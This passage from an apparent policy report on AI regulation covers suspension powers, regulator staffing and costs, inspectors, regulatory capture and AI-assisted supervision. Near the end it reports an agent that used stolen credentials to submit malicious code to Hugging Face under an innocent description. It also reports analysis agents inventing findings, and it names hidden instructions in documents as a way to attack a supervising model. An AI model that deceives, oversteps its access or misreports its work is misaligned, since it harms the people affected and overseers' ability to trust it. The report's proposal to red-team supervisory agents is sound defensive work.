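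The test in Maldonado's proposal is sensible for a narrow jailbreak but would be too rigid as a general rule. A hosted model may be easier to use, or much cheaper to run at scale, than an open model with the same abilities. If criminals were using a hosted model to attack hospitals, stopping it would help even if some of them later found a substitute.

A British regulator can suspend a British caterer but has little power over an operator abroad that serves British customers. It can ask British banks to refuse the agent's payments and app stores to remove its software, which would stop most ordinary businesses but not a determined criminal. The US government, however, could shut off Fable 5 in Britain without consulting anyone there. Some European lawmakers took this as a reason for the EU to build its own AI industry. The European Commission can also restrict or recall models on the EU market,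 so one model may eventually face conflicting decisions from several authorities.

A formal agreement could at least give foreign regulators enough notice to warn hospitals and banks. Such notice would be hard to arrange in an emergency like June's, when even the developer had none.

### Arthur Andersen and firms that seem too important to stop

If a developer supplies the model behind thousands of hospitals, banks and shops, its lawyers will argue that the economy cannot do without it. People said similar things about the five largest audit firms, but the economy kept going after one of them, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002.

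Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff destroyed many Enron documents, and in March 2002 prosecutors announced criminal charges against the firm for obstruction of justice. Clients began to leave at once, months before the verdict. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission would not accept audits from a convicted firm, Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

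American companies continued to get audits. Most of Andersen's clients moved to one of the four remaining large firms, often along with the people who had worked on their accounts. The SEC made this easier by letting clients that could not get an audit finished in time file unaudited accounts and replace them with audited ones within 60 days. So a very large firm can lose its permission to operate without causing its customers to fail, if competitors offer the same service and the regulator gives customers time to switch.

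Several AI developers sell models that can do most of the same work, and many agents can switch between them. But if a developer with a third of the market stopped overnight, the others might not have enough chips to serve its customers. The data centres would remain, as Andersen's accountants did, and competitors could rent them within weeks. June's shutdown did not test whether competitors could take on a developer's customers, because Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models.

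Andersen's case also shows the danger of punishing first and hearing the appeal later. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury wrong instructions. The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and it came almost three years too late to save the firm. The charge alone had driven its clients away, so no regulator had needed to revoke anything. A suspended AI developer could lose its customers in the same way, so a quick appeal matters even when the suspension is meant to be temporary.

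The market had also become more concentrated. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, a second collapse would have left only three large audit firms. The government deferred prosecution, and KPMG paid $456 million. Deferring may well have been right, but it meant one of the most severe penalties was no longer realistic for the biggest firms.

A regulator of AI developers could reach that point sooner, because there are so few at the frontier. It can keep the threat of revocation credible by requiring hospitals, banks and other critical customers to have a second supplier and to practise switching to it, perhaps once a year. This costs money, and the backup model may perform worse. But a hospital without a backup would also be in trouble if its supplier went bankrupt or had a long technical failure, both of which are more likely than revocation.

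## The staff, money and tools a regulator would need

A regulator that requires hospitals to practise switching suppliers needs staff who know which hospitals depend on which model. Every other power requires staff too. The table roughly estimates how many staff a regulator would need in a country that licenses 10 frontier developers and 2,000 operators whose agents handle other people's money. A staff-year is 220 working days of seven and a half hours. The workloads are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change.

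| Work | Assumed load in a year | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 40 new models or major changes at 60 days each, and 400 operator applications at 3 days each | 16 |
| Routine inspection | Two resident inspectors at each developer, and 200 visits to operators at 5 days each | 25 |
| Incident investigation | 10 large incidents at 120 days each, and 90 small ones at 30 days each | 18 |
| Secure handling of evidence | A laboratory for sealed models and logs, with a team of six | 6 |
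| Litigation | Four contested cases at a time, with two lawyers on each | 8 |
| Stopping a service safely | Two people on duty at every hour of the year | 11 |

The regulator would need about 84 people, or roughly 110 with managers and support staff. If each costs $300,000 a year in pay, pension, office and equipment, staff would cost $33 million. Testing 40 models at $500,000 of computing each would add $20 million, and computing for investigations would add nearly $8 million more. The total would be about $60 million.

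Some of these entries are larger than they look. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes nearly 11 employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,650 of them. The evidence laboratory would hold other people's email and copies of models worth billions, which makes it a target for thieves, so it needs its own security engineers and computers with no connection to the internet. The lawyers would have to start work before a dispute begins, because a five-day review like the one in aviation would leave them no time to assemble a file.

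The total depends on the assumptions. If a model assessment took 120 days instead of 60, licensing alone would need another 11 people. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that the most informative tests may be expensive.

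### What 10 or 100 investigations would cost

A regulator can estimate what an investigation would need from at least one real case. METR and Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for six days, or 18 person-days, and used about $400,000 of computing to read some 1,300 transcripts, about $308 each. The 18 person-days are a minimum because they leave out work done elsewhere. Four weeks passed between the agreement and the published report, so the total would be 60 person-days if all three people worked full time throughout.

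A public investigator would probably need another 60 days. OpenAI's own staff assembled and explained the data. A regulator facing a less helpful company would need engineers to do part of that work, and officials to deal with objections to the draft. The fuller estimates below therefore assume 120 days for each large incident, at the same $300,000 a staff-year. In the mixed caseload, 10 incidents are as large as July's, and the other 90 each need a quarter of the staff time and a tenth of the computing.

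| Incidents in a year | Staff-years | Staff cost | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large, days on site only | 0.8 | $0.2 million | $4 million | $4.2 million |
| 10 large, fuller estimate | 5.5 | $1.6 million | $4 million | $5.6 million |
| 100 large, days on site only | 8.2 | $2.5 million | $40 million | $42.5 million |
| 100 large, fuller estimate | 54.5 | $16.4 million | $40 million | $56.4 million |
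| 100 mixed, fuller estimate | 17.7 | $5.3 million | $7.6 million | $12.9 million |

Computing costs more than people in every row of the table. That result depends on one unusually large incident and on the price of one company's model in August 2026. Prices may fall, but transcripts may get longer, which would raise the cost. A statute could require the developer to supply the computing, as OpenAI did for METR, though the regulator would then rely on the developer's model to investigate the developer.

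The estimate excludes court cases and compensation. It assumes that somebody reports the incidents and that METR's method is good enough, although METR's researchers had to rely on software for much of the reading.

### Testing bodies and bodies that can punish

No public body had all the staff, money and legal power this work would need in 2026.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
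|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 in August, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit by late September | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's, in July |
| Money | Part of the European Commission's budget | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a loan |
| Can it test models? | Yes, with or without the developer's agreement | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees |
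| Can it compel or punish? | Yes, with demands for information, fines and limits on sales | No | No |

The EU has the strongest powers but few people to use them on the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for evaluations at the end of July. Days later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people. They cannot all have joined that unit, which had only about 40 staff in late September, according to a New York Times count cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole office at 145 staff and cites an estimate that supervising the most powerful models would take more than 150. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders'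 *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

The office has still begun to use its investigatory powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A small office can send such letters cheaply, but it needs engineers to judge the replies.

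Britain has the better-funded laboratory, the AI Security Institute, which can use public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion as well as its yearly budget. October's Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. On the estimate above, the £40 million would pay for about four years of the mixed caseload.

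But AISI depends on developers for access. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that AISI had "once again" received major American models before their release, which suggests its access had lapsed. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that the government's new plans contained no regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

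The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in 2026. It has the least money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* found that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been told to report informally to a White House office.

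In June a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed far more for the centre, $100 million a year for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A separate bill that a House committee approved that month would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Both figures are authorisations, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

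The count at the start of this section suggests that $20 million would not be enough for a licensing authority, even if the count is too high by half. That sum would pay for a competent testing laboratory. A budget of $100 million could cover all the tasks on the list, with some money left for a bad year.

Money alone would not have changed what happened to Anthropic's models in June. The centre appears to have tested the models days before the Commerce Department's order, and its head was reportedly briefed on what they could do, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence. Although the centre is part of the same department, the officials who could stop the service did not have to consult it, and they published no technical findings.

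Combining testing and punishment in one office would fix that, but it could make developers less willing to share unreleased models, which they show AISI partly because it cannot fine them. A better arrangement might keep the testers separate and require the enforcers to get the testers' written assessment before issuing any order, or within three days of issuing an emergency one. The law would also have to say when the testers must pass on what they find. Otherwise, they could learn of a grave danger and keep it quiet to protect their access to models.

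### Inspectors who stay on site

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They work there full time, watch operations and repairs, and can call in specialists. Once they have passed the identity, security and radiation checks, the plant must let them go wherever its regular employees can. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

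Evaluators invited by Anthropic have some of the access that plant inspectors have. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, while a plant's owner cannot choose its inspectors or send them away.

Placing inspectors on site is still not enough. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor over several years, and the resident inspectors missed the damage. Workers found the hole in March 2002. The Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the agency did this largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

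Two inspectors at each of 10 AI developers would cost only about $6 million a year. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they would need accounts on the systems that train, test and monitor models more than a pass to the building, because a developer's most important activity happens in computer systems, often at several sites and in rented data centres. Nuclear plants also change slowly, whereas an inspector who spent seven years at an AI developer would see dozens of models and might come to think like a colleague. A limit of three or four years seems better, with the two inspectors leaving at different times so that one always knows the company.

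### What inspections achieve

Whether more inspectors make anyone safer is an empirical matter, and two experiments on other industries give different answers.

California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 businesses inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales, and the inspected businesses were no more likely to close. Because the agency chose at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors picking businesses that were about to improve anyway.

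In the state of Gujarat, where assigned auditors had reported more truthfully, extra government inspections had much less effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator to roughly double the inspection rate at half of about 960 plants for two years. They allocated the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the rest.

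The researchers blame poor targeting. The regulator mainly punished extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also infer from the model that officials had poor information about who was polluting and would have done even better with good measurements.

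An inspection probably changes behaviour only if the inspector is likely to find a fault and the fault has consequences, which may explain why the two results differ. The Californian agency drew its random sample from industries it already knew to be dangerous, and an inspector who found an unguarded machine could order a repair and impose a fine. In Gujarat, a plant just over the limit could expect few consequences.

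A regulator of AI agents has reason to concentrate on the operators and developers that can do the most harm. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who wants the EU to concentrate on the few most capable developers instead of waiting for a major incident. To decide whom to target, a regulator could use mismatches between an agent's log and a bank's records, as well as reports from employees. The European Commission has set up a confidential channel for such reports.

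Some inspections, perhaps one in ten, should stay random. An operator with no complaints may be careful or may be good at hiding problems, and the regulator can find out which only by visiting at random. Random visits would also let the regulator repeat the Californian comparison on its own inspections. It would first need to choose an outcome to count, such as unauthorised payments per thousand, because no existing figures on agents are as reliable as injury claims.

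### Pay, fees and regulatory capture

All this depends on whether the regulator can hire technical experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee in July that experts in model testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He suggested short "tours of duty" in government. Rigid pay scales have slowed recruitment in Brussels, Dagens PS reports. The American bill also caps the number of technical experts who can receive special pay. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it too.

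The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American centre's head of AI safety used to lead a team at OpenAI. Without such people, inspectors might not know which records to request. But an official who hopes to return to a developer at several times the salary has a reason not to offend it. This can lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

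The evidence on this "revolving door" is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator through 284 accounting cases. Overall, the lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had pursued their cases more aggressively, presumably because a good record impressed employers. But the study found signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, and where the defending firm already employed many former officials. AI officials would be closer to these situations, because they would have perhaps 10 frontier developers to work for and people in the field would know each other.

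Banning the regulator's staff from owning shares in developers is an easy safeguard. The regulator could also require former officials to wait a year before working for a company they had inspected, though a longer wait would deter the best applicants. Higher pay would help the regulator recruit staff and keep them independent. Doubling the assumed cost of the 84 specialists would add about $25 million a year, which is small compared with the damage from one badly handled emergency.

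Developers could fund the regulator through fees. Licence holders fund nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work this way. They have recently paid about $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for particular reviews. Fees from the firms it supervises also fund the FCA. Unlike Gujarat's plants, which paid auditors in a market, these companies cannot take their fees to a more lenient regulator. If 10 developers shared the $60 million, each would pay $6 million, close to the annual fee for a reactor.

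A regulator funded by a few AI developers would lose a large share of its income each time it revoked a licence. With 10 developers, revoking one's licence would cost the regulator 10% of its fees, whereas closing one of America's more than 90 reactors costs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 1%. The law should therefore let the treasury cover the gap until the next year's fees come in. Fines should also go to the treasury, so that the regulator does not profit from imposing them.

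Fees would not protect a regulator from politicians. In April the White House removed the American centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A fixed term and a requirement to give reasons for a dismissal would make such a removal harder. They would also protect an official whom the industry had captured, so Congress would need to keep some way of removing such an official.

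### Supervision by AI

Even 110 people could not read what 2,000 operators' agents do in a day. After talking to companies, DRCF (2026) concluded that agents act faster than the human-speed processes for checking them. The companies suggested releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in use, which also requires software.

The FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator". National Law Review describes a recent speech by the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, about an agent that will supervise the transaction reports of around 9,000 small wholesale firms. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day. It is also building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its money-laundering rules in 2028. It plans to use generative AI to review documents that firms send in. The FCA aims to free supervisors for harder cases.

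No supervisor could read a billion rows a day, so only software can do the routine screening. But if the agent wrongly flagged even one row in a million, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours, a full day's work for 33 people. Supervisors under that pressure will either stop reading the alerts carefully or raise the threshold, and will then miss some real abuse. The Mills Review, which recommended the change, says the FCA will have to calibrate its tolerances and thresholds.

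METR's AI analysis agents produced well over 1,000 pages, many of them hard to follow. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

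The FCA's staff must therefore still be able to check the cases the agent clears, not only those it flags. If they examine 300 cleared firms at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the agent is wrong about no more than 1% of the firms it clears, which could still mean 90 firms out of 9,000. If a firm is large enough to damage the market, a person should read its reports whatever the agent concludes.

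Staff must be able to trace any alert back to the original record. An official who proposes a fine should open the trading or bank data, repeat the calculation and explain it to the firm without referring to the agent's summary. A firm could also hide instructions in a document for the model that reads it. Staff can test for this by planting false reports and hidden instructions and counting how many the agent catches. A few of them will need to understand the software well enough to change it, or the regulator will depend on its supplier to answer every complaint.

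Finally, the regulator's staff must be able to work without its AI agent. The FCA expects firms to keep a fallback and to know how far they rely on a single AI model. If the FCA's own agent had run on Claude Fable 5 in June, a US government order would have shut it down on a Friday evening, and on Monday staff would have had to decide without it which of 9,000 firms to look at first.
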